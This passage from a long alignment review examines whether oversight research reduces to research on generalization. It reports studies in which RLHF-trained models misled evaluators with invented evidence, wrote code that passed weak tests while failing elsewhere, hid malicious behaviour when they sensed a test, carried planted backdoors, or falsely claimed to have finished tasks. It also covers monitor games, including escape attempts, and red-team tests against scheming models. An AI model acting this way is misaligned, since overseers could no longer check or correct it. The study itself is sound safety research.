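The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the model with feedback from a stand-in for human judgment, then asked people to judge its work from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

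Evaluators in a pilot study typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. To stand in for them, the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests available for each problem. A correct program had to pass about 34 on average, so an incorrect one could still be rewarded. For reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of question and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots.

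| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, but the work was barely more accurate. In the first reading test, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after.

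The trained models defended wrong answers with invented evidence, selective quotations, and consistent but false arguments. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed on other inputs. Training reinforced whatever earned approval, though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone and the results don't show that they intended to.

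This is evidence about a faulty training signal more than about the generalization assumption. In the programming task, a wrong program earned full reward if it passed two simple tests, so the signal favored the wrong behavior. But the results also show some unwelcome generalization, because the models never trained on the evaluators' verdicts, yet what they learned from the stand-ins also worked on the evaluators.

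The time limits may make the effect larger than it would be with careful overseers. The reading questions were checkable, since people with unlimited time had settled the correct answers. However, people without a time limit also gave the verdicts used to train the first reading reward model, and this didn't prevent the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might have become more accurate instead. A method that had detected deliberately planted flaws from a model's activations did no better than chance here.

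### What known answers can and cannot tell

All these experiments need correct answers to measure the result. Burns and colleagues note that such answers would not be available for the superhuman models they have in mind. Hase and colleagues say their findings may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could settle, such as open problems in science.

A policy that gives true answers and one that gives the overseer's answers have identical records on questions people can check. The experiments can tell them apart because the researchers can also score them on questions the overseer got wrong. Each experiment therefore shows which policy training produced in that case. Applying the result to a model whose answers nobody can check requires judging that the two cases are alike.

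Clymer and colleagues compare such experiments to testing airplane parts in wind tunnels. Wind tunnels are useful because engineers understand how airflow around a small part relates to airflow around a full-sized one, and because they can eventually fly the airplane and compare the results. Researchers have no comparable theory of generalization, and they cannot check how well a model generalizes to questions people cannot judge.

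Researchers can look for trends, for example by steadily widening the gap between supervisor and student. So far the trends differ by task, with larger students recovering more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. Nobody knows whether the questions an overseer can't check are more like the language questions or the chess puzzles.

Requiring known answers probably also makes the results too optimistic. People tend to write about questions they have settled, so the answers may already be in a model's training data. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out and recommend questions that are private or were written after that data ends. Such questions remove the risk of memorized answers, but somebody still knows the answers.

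Some differences from the real problem are easier to reduce. Burns and colleagues suggest having people label questions outside their expertise, so that the student learns from human mistakes instead of a small model's. Experts could then count how many of those mistakes the student repeats. This would test their main worry directly, because the student would be learning from people, whom it is best at imitating.

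## Can a model's knowledge be read without trusting generalization?

The experiments on generalization all needed somebody who knew the answers. Other methods look for the truth inside the model or compare its answers with one another, so developers can at least run them when nobody knows the answers. If one of these methods worked, overseers wouldn't have to assume that training on checkable questions had made the model honest about the rest. But each method makes its own assumption, which may or may not be easier to defend.

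### Answers that fit together

If a statement is true, its negation is false, and people can use this fact without knowing which of the two is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used it to build a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and ran the model on both versions. They searched the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for a pattern that gave the two versions opposite scores.

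Let p⁺ be the probability that the "yes" version is true, according to the pattern, and p⁻ the probability that the "no" version is. The search makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes patterns that give 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 scores 1.13. The search uses no labels and doesn't change the model.

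Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few features in a language model other than truth to flip when a statement is negated. But "a typical person would believe this" also flips, so a human simulator's reports would pass the test perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues pursued this kind of criticism in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the 2023 paper showed CCS may sort statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them rather than by whether they are correct.

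*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains where CCS relies on the assumption. CCS first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the added "yes" or "no". It then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge, with no guarantee that it is.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a whole set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It scores a set by

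α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets how much predictability counts. Calling two different answers to the same math problem correct is a contradiction.

Suppose the model has to label four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. A set of labels can favor either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating without contradicting itself. The set that favors honesty and correct code scores higher because it matches the model's existing concept of "harmless". The search for labels starts with about eight random ones, then adds or revises one at a time. The model is then trained on the finished set.

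| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

The reference labels were correct answers, except in the third row, where they were individual people's preferences. The last row comes closest to the overseer's problem, because people got only about 60% of those questions right. There, ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, although the scores came from another Anthropic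 reward model.

The ICM paper also includes a task on which the method had to fail. The researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it matters to an overseer whether "true" is more prominent than "what people would believe".

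In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They describe debate as exactly a search for the set of answers to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability, and ICM as closely related to that search. They argue that the supervision is already in the model from pretraining. Their guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy that rises as the pretrained model gets closer to the process that generates the right answers.

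That process is a problem for questions people can't check, because pretraining text includes mistakes that nearly everyone makes. The most probable set of answers may therefore be popular but wrong. ICM removes the need to trust generalization from human labels, but people must instead trust what the model absorbed from human writing.

### Harder tests

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, other ways of reading activations, and a method similar to ICM that takes less compute, all under conditions closer to real use. They also tested methods trained on easy questions, and found that none of the methods they tested was reliable.

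One test used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked about accuracy, all but one family of methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. In another test, they added a note to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy less, presumably because it is less prominent to the model.

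In a third test, the methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. Developers looking for rare attacks will have mostly harmless examples, so the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The only method that scored above 0.75 was trained on separate, easy questions, and it did so only with the larger of two models.

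The methods also gave about as much confidence to political value judgments as to arithmetic, so an overseer could not have used that confidence to tell which questions the model could answer.

These tests leave out ICM itself and any method that retrains the model, and some of the question mixtures are artificial. But the failures would be hard to notice in practice. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't detect. With no known cases to test on, a method that doesn't work may seem to work until it misses something catastrophic.

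### Would enough checks leave only honesty?

Negation is a weak check, and developers could add many more. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes several alignment techniques as ways to catch a model in a contradiction:

- Its answer to a whole task should match the answer it gives when someone splits the task up.
- Its behavior should match its own explanations and critiques.
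- It should give the same answer when people ask a question in different ways, especially if it can't share information between them.
- Its claims should match those of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods.
- They should fit what researchers understand about its inner workings.
- They should obey the rules of logic and probability.
- Its behavior should match its own reading of the principles developers give it.

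A model that passes every check either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Each check makes it harder for a model to lie successfully, and Leike hopes to make it too hard for even the best models. Developers could partly test this by training models to lie and seeing how many checks they pass.

A human simulator, however, takes every answer from a person's picture of the world, so most of its answers agree with one another with little extra computation, and it doesn't have to keep track of invented stories. The check against the model's inner workings is the most promising on the list because it doesn't depend on what the model says.

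Christiano had argued about this with a commenter in 2021, under his post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He proposed an experiment with a model that knows English and French, overseen by people who know only English. They would train it to answer questions about French grammar and literal meaning, then ask about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. French speakers could then check the answers.

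The commenter put the chance of a bad result above 80%. Christiano suggested also training the model to give plausible, coherent answers to the questions nobody could check. The commenter thought this might only hide the problem, since training for plausible answers tends to produce plausible errors.

Christiano replied that every check eliminates some bad policies for answering questions. After enough checks, perhaps only a few isolated policies would remain, and the question would be whether honesty is the easiest of them to learn. A model can't stay coherent under questioning unless it understands what people mean by their words, so he thought it would already have learned most of what honesty requires. The commenter doubted that the remaining policies would be isolated, because complete honesty would pass the checks, but so would coherent answers that were often wrong and every degree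 of inaccuracy in between.

Christiano asked what such a coherent but inaccurate policy would be. The human simulator is one possible answer. His position still has some force, because he had in mind answers that look coherent however people investigate them, and the 2026 stress tests used far simpler checks. Christiano said that nobody had really done the experiment, and the commenter agreed, so both their expectations were guesses.

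### Linear probes

A probe reads a model's activations directly. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at some point in the model, a linear probe computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and says "true" when the total is above zero. Researchers usually choose the weights w and the constant b by training on statements they have labeled. CCS trains a linear probe without labels, though someone still has to decide which end of its scale means "true".

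Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran the standard early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for example, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high if the prompt named Bob. They trained each of eight base models on 12 kinds of question separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

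They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's own answer matches the correct one, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two can differ in prompts with Bob, so those prompts were used to test which one the probes had learned. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept reporting the correct answer, even when the model gave Bob's answer instead.

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. A separate method flagged untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95 by detecting unusual activations, without labeled examples.

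This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while saying something else, and that a probe trained on honest cases can find that truth. But these models learned the correct answers and Bob's mistakes in the same training, with a name determining which to give. If a model became deceptive on its own, a probe may not be able to find the correct answer as easily. The probe also had to generalize from Alice to Bob, and anyone using this method on a new model would have to assume that the probe generalizes there as it did in these models.

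Newer work studies lies that models weren't taught to tell. Anthropic collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 kinds of situations that encourage lying. In one kind, researchers ask a factual question neutrally, then apply pressure and see whether the model contradicts its earlier answer. This avoids guessing at the model's intentions, but it assumes that the neutral answer shows what the model believes. A human simulator would give the same false answer both times, so the test would not count it as a lie.

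### Training with a lie detector

*Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that simple probes can identify 95–99% of deceptive responses. If training penalized every response a probe flagged, the model could earn reward either by becoming honest or by learning to lie without setting off the probe.

The researchers found that models became honest only if the detector caught a large share of lies, a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest original, and the model learned from responses other than those it had just generated. The first two conditions can be hard to confirm on questions whose answers people can't check, which is where they matter most. Nobody can count the lies a detector misses on such questions, and a developer who already had a model known to be honest about them would not need the detector.

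*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) follows up on a version that uses the detector to pick out suspicious responses while people label the training data. Such a detector might let labelers spend their time where it is most useful, but it doesn't help them judge a response that they can't check and the detector misses.

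### Asking the model

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehavior. In one approach, the model has a separate place to confess after its normal answer. The training pressures that made the answer dishonest don't apply to the confession, so they give the model no incentive to lie there.

Training on self-reports collected by Wang and colleagues raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% in five kinds of situation outside the training data. But this training seems to work only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied, so developers have to catch some lies first. They can catch some false claims to have finished a task, for example, which OpenAI's o3 sometimes made. The honesty learned from such cases then has to generalize to situations where developers have no evidence that the model lied.

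Anthropic points out that honesty training and lie detection can support each other. Developers could train an honest copy of a model and ask it whether the original's statements were lies, either before releasing the original or, more speculatively, while training it. The copy would have the original's knowledge, which a human auditor lacks. But developers would still have to assume that the copy's honesty generalizes to questions they can't check.

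A model may also lack the self-knowledge to confess. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behavior with how they behave, and finds the descriptions generic. Repeated answers agreed closely (reliability between 0.8 and 0.95), so the problem wasn't random variation. Promising anonymity didn't stop models from denying faults. Giving them a deniable way to admit to flattering users produced a useful signal from only one model, and that signal came from how often the model chose the evasive answer.

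Developers can train a second model to read the first model's activations and answer questions about them in words, instead of asking the first model directly. This second model is the reporter in the diamond vault example. Developers can check its answers only about things they know are in the activations, such as the text the first model has just read or a secret they trained into it. Even a correct answer may be a guess from the surrounding text, so a fair test needs secrets that can't be guessed from that text.

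### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to read some activations without training a reporter or labeling anything as true. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the words the model produces, now or later. For layer ℓ, they compute

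J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts. Here h(ℓ) is the model's internal state at that layer, and the derivative says how much the final state moves when h(ℓ) moves. Multiplying a particular state by J, and converting the result into scores for words, gives a list of what that state generally inclines the model to say.

The words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". In other cases, the list showed that a model had noticed a bug in code or recognized that a search result contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

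Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used for training, and the lens's list of words for it included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its list included "secretly" and "trick".

They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of its representations, but can't report most of its processing. When they suppressed this set, a model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Christiano worries that putting a model's knowledge into words takes extra machinery. For knowledge in this set, much of that machinery seems to exist already, so an honest reporter might be fairly easy to learn. A plan to fool the vault's camera would probably use this set too, if it took several steps of reasoning.

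The lens may miss knowledge outside the set. A model that had merely acquired a habit of choosing rigged constants, for example, might never represent "rigged" in a form it could say. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary. A single word doesn't express a full claim, so "bias" could appear either because a model is exploiting a bias or because it is trying to avoid one.

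The lens replaces the generalization assumption with the assumption that an activation's effect, averaged over ordinary text, also indicates what the activation means in an unusual situation. The results from the two misbehaving models support this. But the researchers knew what each model had learned, so they could recognize the words that revealed it.

### Two models with the same record

A model that learned the intended rule, to write sound code, could have the same perfect record with the code reviewer as a model that learned to write code he can't fault. More tests on checkable questions don't change the odds of which rule a model learned, but evidence from its internals can. This is the best reason for optimism about reading a model's knowledge.

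Suppose the word "secretly" appears in the activations of 60% of models trained to hide flaws and 3% of models trained normally. If the two rules start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule, finding the word makes the rival rule 20 times as likely as the intended one. Not finding it is weaker evidence, making the intended rule only about 2.4 times as likely as the rival, because 40% of the models trained to hide flaws would also lack the word.

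Gurnee and colleagues found that during some safety evaluations, a model's activations contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it knew it was being tested. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behavior that it had otherwise concealed. Before the change, its answers had looked like those of a well-behaved model, and more tests of the same kind could have kept producing such answers.

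But researchers would have to measure the 60% and 3% in the example on models in which they had planted secrets. Planting a secret usually means training on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a clearer mark than a motive that develops over months of ordinary training. If so, the true figure for an unplanted secret might be 5% instead of 60%, and the absence of a warning would be almost no evidence that the model has no secret. The method still relies on an assumption about generalization, but the assumption is now about what the model's activations mean rather than how it answers.

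That may be an improvement, because researchers can vary how they plant a secret and see which signs persist. They can also combine methods. Mallen and colleagues point out that reading activations is useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Christiano gave another reason to hope that honesty generalizes more easily than other behavior. There is one intended way to translate a model's picture of the world into human terms, whereas good decisions don't follow any single rule. He suggested relying on generalization only where it seems likely to work, such as for plain questions about what is happening now, and giving the answers to overseers to use in debate and amplification.

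## Does oversight research reduce to research on generalization?

Christiano's suggestion relies on both generalization and oversight, but step 6 of the argument gives oversight a smaller role. According to step 6, better oversight only moves the boundary between checkable and uncheckable questions, and the problem beyond the boundary is getting models to report what they know. Step 6 would be wrong if overseers with enough help could judge every decision that matters, and misleading if most of the danger came from decisions that people could judge in principle but don't have the resources to.

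### Two kinds of optimism

In his 2021 comments arguing with Christiano, the machine learning researcher Jonathan Uesato distinguished two hopes (*All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*). "Optimism about generalization" is the hope that models trained on easier decisions will also handle important ones that people can't train them on directly. "Optimism about scalable oversight" is the hope that there are few or no decisions people never get right, and that people won't have to hand any of those to a model. Models could still help indirectly, for example by summarizing the arguments on both sides or producing scientific findings that people can check.

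Christiano had sorted questions into four groups in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*: those that people can answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and those that people never get right. Developers can train a model on the first three groups. But this gives them only two examples of a jump to a harder kind of question, and they would be relying on the model to make a third jump, to the questions people never get right.

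Uesato thought a bad result in the proposed experiment with French would count against optimism about generalization but not against optimism about oversight, and Christiano agreed. They disagreed about how long oversight would be enough. Christiano accepted that people might get a lot of useful work out of AI before oversight failed, but he wanted an approach that would keep working however capable models became. He expected that people would eventually need both oversight and honest generalization. Uesato was more optimistic about oversight and more pessimistic about honest generalization.

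Even Christiano's preferred way of strengthening overseers, imitative generalization, led back to generalization. It searches for knowledge that would let people make good predictions themselves. Christiano told Uesato that this knowledge would have to look a lot like a neural network to compete with ordinary AI systems. People would then need to understand why simply trusting a neural network generalizes badly.

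Uesato's second claim, that people don't have to hand the hardest decisions to models, is stronger than it may seem. The code reviewer can't tell whether two unexplained constants are rigged, but he can require the model to compute them by a published recipe from something like the digits of pi, as cryptographers already do. The recipe leaves a dishonest designer far less freedom, and the reviewer can check that the model followed it. He can therefore avoid the question he couldn't answer without learning anything about how the model generalizes.

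But he can do this only if he knows which choices are dangerous. A large program contains thousands of small choices, and he can't write a rule for a danger he hasn't thought of. People who keep all the hardest decisions for themselves might also lose out to AI systems that use everything they have learned, as might people who rely only on checkable facts.

The two also discussed whether amplification is just another consistency check. Suppose a model outputs 97 for the number of primes below 512, 75 for the number between 512 and 1,024, and 173 for the total. Amplification computes the total from the parts, so training corrects it to 172. A penalty for inconsistency could instead train the model to change 97 to 98. Christiano agreed that this makes consistency checks look worse, though he wasn't sure how much it mattered. Amplification still needs the parts to be right, but it doesn't reward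 the model for changing them to fit a wrong total.

### When checking is possible but too expensive

Christiano and Uesato were arguing about decisions people never get right. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that the main use of scalable oversight is for decisions people could judge if they spent enough time on each. Models will take so many actions that developers can afford to spend only a little on judging each one. With better oversight, developers get more accurate judgments for the same money.

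Suppose a model proposes 100,000 code changes and a company has 10,000 hours of reviewers' time, or six minutes per change. If it takes two hours to check a change for subtle flaws, the reviewers can properly check only 5,000 changes, or 5%. An assistant that cuts the two hours to six minutes lets them check every change. They could have judged any one of these changes without the assistant, but with it they catch far more flaws.

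Shlegeris thinks this situation matters because much of the risk from AI comes from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that its developers would miss even if they spent the project's whole budget examining it, but very plausible that they would miss one on a realistic budget.

Step 6 leaves out this kind of work. If reviewers check a random 5% of the changes and train the model on their verdicts, the model still has to generalize to the other 95%. But developers can measure how well it does by checking a sample of those, as they would with a spam filter. If a single missed flaw could be catastrophic, a sample isn't enough, and developers need oversight they can practically apply to every change.

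The time each review takes also affects how developers should train. Large models may learn from fewer examples, in which case it could be better to collect a few very careful verdicts. With 10,000 hours, reviewers could spend 100 hours on each of 100 changes. Shlegeris also points out that verdicts can arrive too late even when there are enough of them. An AI agent may sit idle while someone reviews a risky action, and continual training works less well with old feedback. Halving the delay halves Christiano's bound for the low-stakes setting.

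Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between lacking the resources to judge an action and being unable to judge it at all disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, if judging one would take more resources than the whole project. A commenter who had worked on doubly-efficient debate agreed with him about resources and gave obfuscated arguments as an example that involves other difficulties.

### How far does oversight have to reach?

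If oversight fails gradually, developers can ask how far beyond human level it needs to work. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Leike, who was then at OpenAI, wanted to align models trained with up to roughly 10,000 times as much effective computing power as human-level models. He put superintelligence at more than ten billion times as much. He hoped to align models good enough to do alignment research and then have them work on aligning superintelligence.

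Leike guessed that ordinary weak-to-strong training might provide one of the four orders of magnitude, and that the advantage of judging answers over writing them should provide another one or two. That leaves one or two for oversight with AI help and other techniques. Some evidence for the second estimate came from OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF, in which the workers' ability to judge answers was about two to three orders of magnitude ahead of their ability to write them. But he called the target a rough educated guess, partly because computing power is an imperfect measure of ability and because models become much better than people at some tasks before they match them at others.

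Leike disliked taking what he called a "leap of faith on generalization", meaning relying on a model for tasks that nobody can evaluate. A superhuman model should understand when people are taking this leap, so he thought this would be a particularly natural point for it to turn on them. He suggested using weak-to-strong methods in supporting roles instead, for example to check a model that developers had trained through oversight.

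Leike offers a practical alternative to step 6. If oversight works long enough to produce trustworthy AI researchers, people may never have to make the leap themselves. But his plan still relies on generalization for one of its four orders of magnitude, and it later depends on people being able to tell whether the AI researchers' work is right.

Ryan Greenblatt, who discussed these ideas with Shlegeris, doubts that debate or amplification can work for arbitrarily powerful models. He thinks researchers should aim at systems around human level or somewhat above, and he is reasonably optimistic about that goal. Even for these systems, he would like to see work on questions that are hard to check, such as philosophy, strategy and conceptual safety research, and he expects some of that work to rely on generalization.

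Another researcher shared Greenblatt's doubts about methods that build strong oversight out of weak oversight, such as amplification, but thought that methods that draw on a model's own knowledge might work for much more capable systems. The researcher also found it plausible that some form of debate could work for models of any capability, though probably only with substantial new ideas. This supports step 6 only in part, because on this view eliciting latent knowledge is one way past the limits of amplification but may not be the only one.

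### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that may be more capable:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two debaters defend opposite answers.
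- In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program in which another model has tried to hide a fault.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

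A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of winning. Engels and colleagues compared each model's separate ratings as overseer and as opponent with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game rises steadily with general ability between a floor, below which a model can't play, and a ceiling, above which more ability doesn't help.

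They then calculated what would happen in a chain where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, as in recursive reward modeling. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability:

| Steps in the chain | Success if the game favors neither side | Success if the game favors the overseer by 400 points |
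|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

A chain therefore helps only when overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, and even then too many steps make things worse.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their experiments and the best number of steps for each game to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. Their estimates were 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would achieve by picking a side at random. The estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

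How ability affects each side matters as much as these totals. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from ability than the overseers did, but only because they wrote working backdoors more often. They didn't get better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues suggest looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and only the overseer gains much from greater ability.

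The estimates are rough because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive instead of training them to, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the calculation assumes that one step's failures don't affect the next. A 400-point gap also can't be converted into Leike's orders of magnitude, which measure training compute. But if the estimates are even roughly right for real oversight, a chain of overseers would be a poor reason to trust a much stronger model.

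We can't learn much about uncheckable questions from these failures, because the researchers could find out who had won each game. In Backdoor Code, for example, the opponent had to supply an input that triggered its backdoor, so anyone with that input could see the fault. The experiments measure how often a weaker overseer misses something that someone else can confirm, and Shlegeris considers such misses the central problem.

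### Combining the two approaches

Part of the dispute over step 6 is about what "scalable oversight" means. If the term covers every method for training models whose work people struggle to grade, it includes research on generalization and latent knowledge. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Scalable Oversight* lists posts on model internals and weak-to-strong generalization alongside posts on debate. If the term covers only ways of strengthening the overseer, how much those methods can do without a better understanding of generalization remains an open question.

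Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat scalable oversight and weak-to-strong methods as one research direction. Scalable oversight improves the training signal, while weak-to-strong methods improve what a model learns from a bad signal. Both aim to train models well on tasks where people have trouble judging the results. Radhakrishnan and colleagues recommend that researchers combine the two freely and, when testing one, compare it with the other.

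Researchers had a practical reason to study oversight and generalization separately. An overseer in a debate must follow instructions, and when Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote, only fairly recent models could do this well enough. But experiments on generalization are most interesting when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. The weakest supervisor in the OpenAI experiments was trained with about as much compute as GPT-2, a 2019 model, and was far too weak to judge a debate.

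Radhakrishnan and colleagues give two examples of combined methods. In one, a person compares two answers after a model has criticized both, picks the better one and records how confident they are. Developers then train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all the choices with an added term that favors confident predictions.

Suppose the reviewer compares 1,000 pairs of code changes. Unaided, he is confident about 500 of them. The critiques help him with another 200, including the pair with the flawed file-path check, where he confirms the flaw by testing it. He remains unsure about 300, some of which involve unexplained constants. Better oversight has given the reward model 200 more good examples, and leaving out the unsure choices keeps his guesses out of its training data. How it scores changes with unexplained constants still depends on generalization.

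The second method combines amplification with deliberate noise. A person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the combined answers. Developers add random errors to these answers, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than a simulation of the person and the weaker model.

Suppose the combined process answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 of them wrong in a consistent way. A perfect simulator of the process agrees with all 1,000 answers, and a truthful model agrees with 980. If developers add noise by reversing a random 10% of the answers, the simulator agrees with 900 on average and the truthful model with 884. The noise shrinks the simulator's lead from 20 to 16 but doesn't eliminate it. If the noise makes training favor the truthful model, it has to do so by changing what is easy for the learning method to learn,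 which is a matter of inductive bias.

Leike listed eight combinations, including training a company's strongest model to judge new debates using people's verdicts in earlier ones. He also suggested using oversight wherever it works and weak-to-strong methods for the remaining tasks, such as those where judging an answer is no easier than producing one. He noted that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained this way holds up when another model searches for answers it overrates.

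The combined methods support a weaker version of step 6. Research on generalization matters to all of them because none can give the model a correct score for every question. But oversight determines which examples the model learns from, and that choice can affect how the model generalizes, as in CoinRun.

### Which methods can researchers test against a hostile model?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose two ways to test both approaches. For models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, they recommend the design from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which uses tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and current models can't do alone. Researchers hide the specialists' answers, have ordinary people and models work on the tasks together, and compare their answers with the specialists'. The design works equally well for debate, critiques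 and weak-to-strong training.

The other test assumes that the model is scheming, meaning it behaves well only to mislead its overseers. One team designs an oversight method, and an opposing team trains copies of the model to defeat that method. The first team must then use those copies and show that its method still works.

For example, the opposing team could train a model to write sound code when it expects the reviewer to catch a flaw, and to plant a flaw otherwise. The team knows where the flaws are, so it can count how many the reviewer catches with and without an AI critic. If the critic helps the reviewer catch nearly all of them, the method has passed a demanding test.

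A method that relies only on generalization is unlikely to pass this kind of test. The model writes sound code wherever the reviewer can score it, so its training examples look just like an honest model's. It misbehaves only where he has no reliable scores to correct it with. A commenter on the post by Radhakrishnan and colleagues predicts that no weak-to-strong method will do well on such tests, but that some oversight methods will. The commenter therefore considers oversight the more reliable response to models that deliberately misbehave when they think nobody can tell.

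The best argument against a complete reduction is probably that oversight can provide evidence of safety without assuming that the model is honest, at least for flaws that reviewers can recognize with help. Results about how models usually generalize don't provide this kind of evidence, because a scheming model may be an exception.

The test may be unfair to some methods, though. If a method reads a model's activations, the opposing team must be allowed to change those activations in training, and it may alter them more thoroughly than a real scheming model could. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't know how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods would work on scheming models, but they don't consider this fatal. The test also assumes that researchers haven't learned enough about inductive bias to rule out scheming, which is one thing they hope to learn from studying generalization.

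Oversight also fails the test on questions that the reviewer can't check even with help. If the opposing team trains a model to rig its constants and doesn't give the critic the secret number, the reviewer will miss every rigged pair. The overseeing team would learn from the test where its oversight stops working, but not how to make the model honest beyond that point.

### Where do developers and institutes stand?

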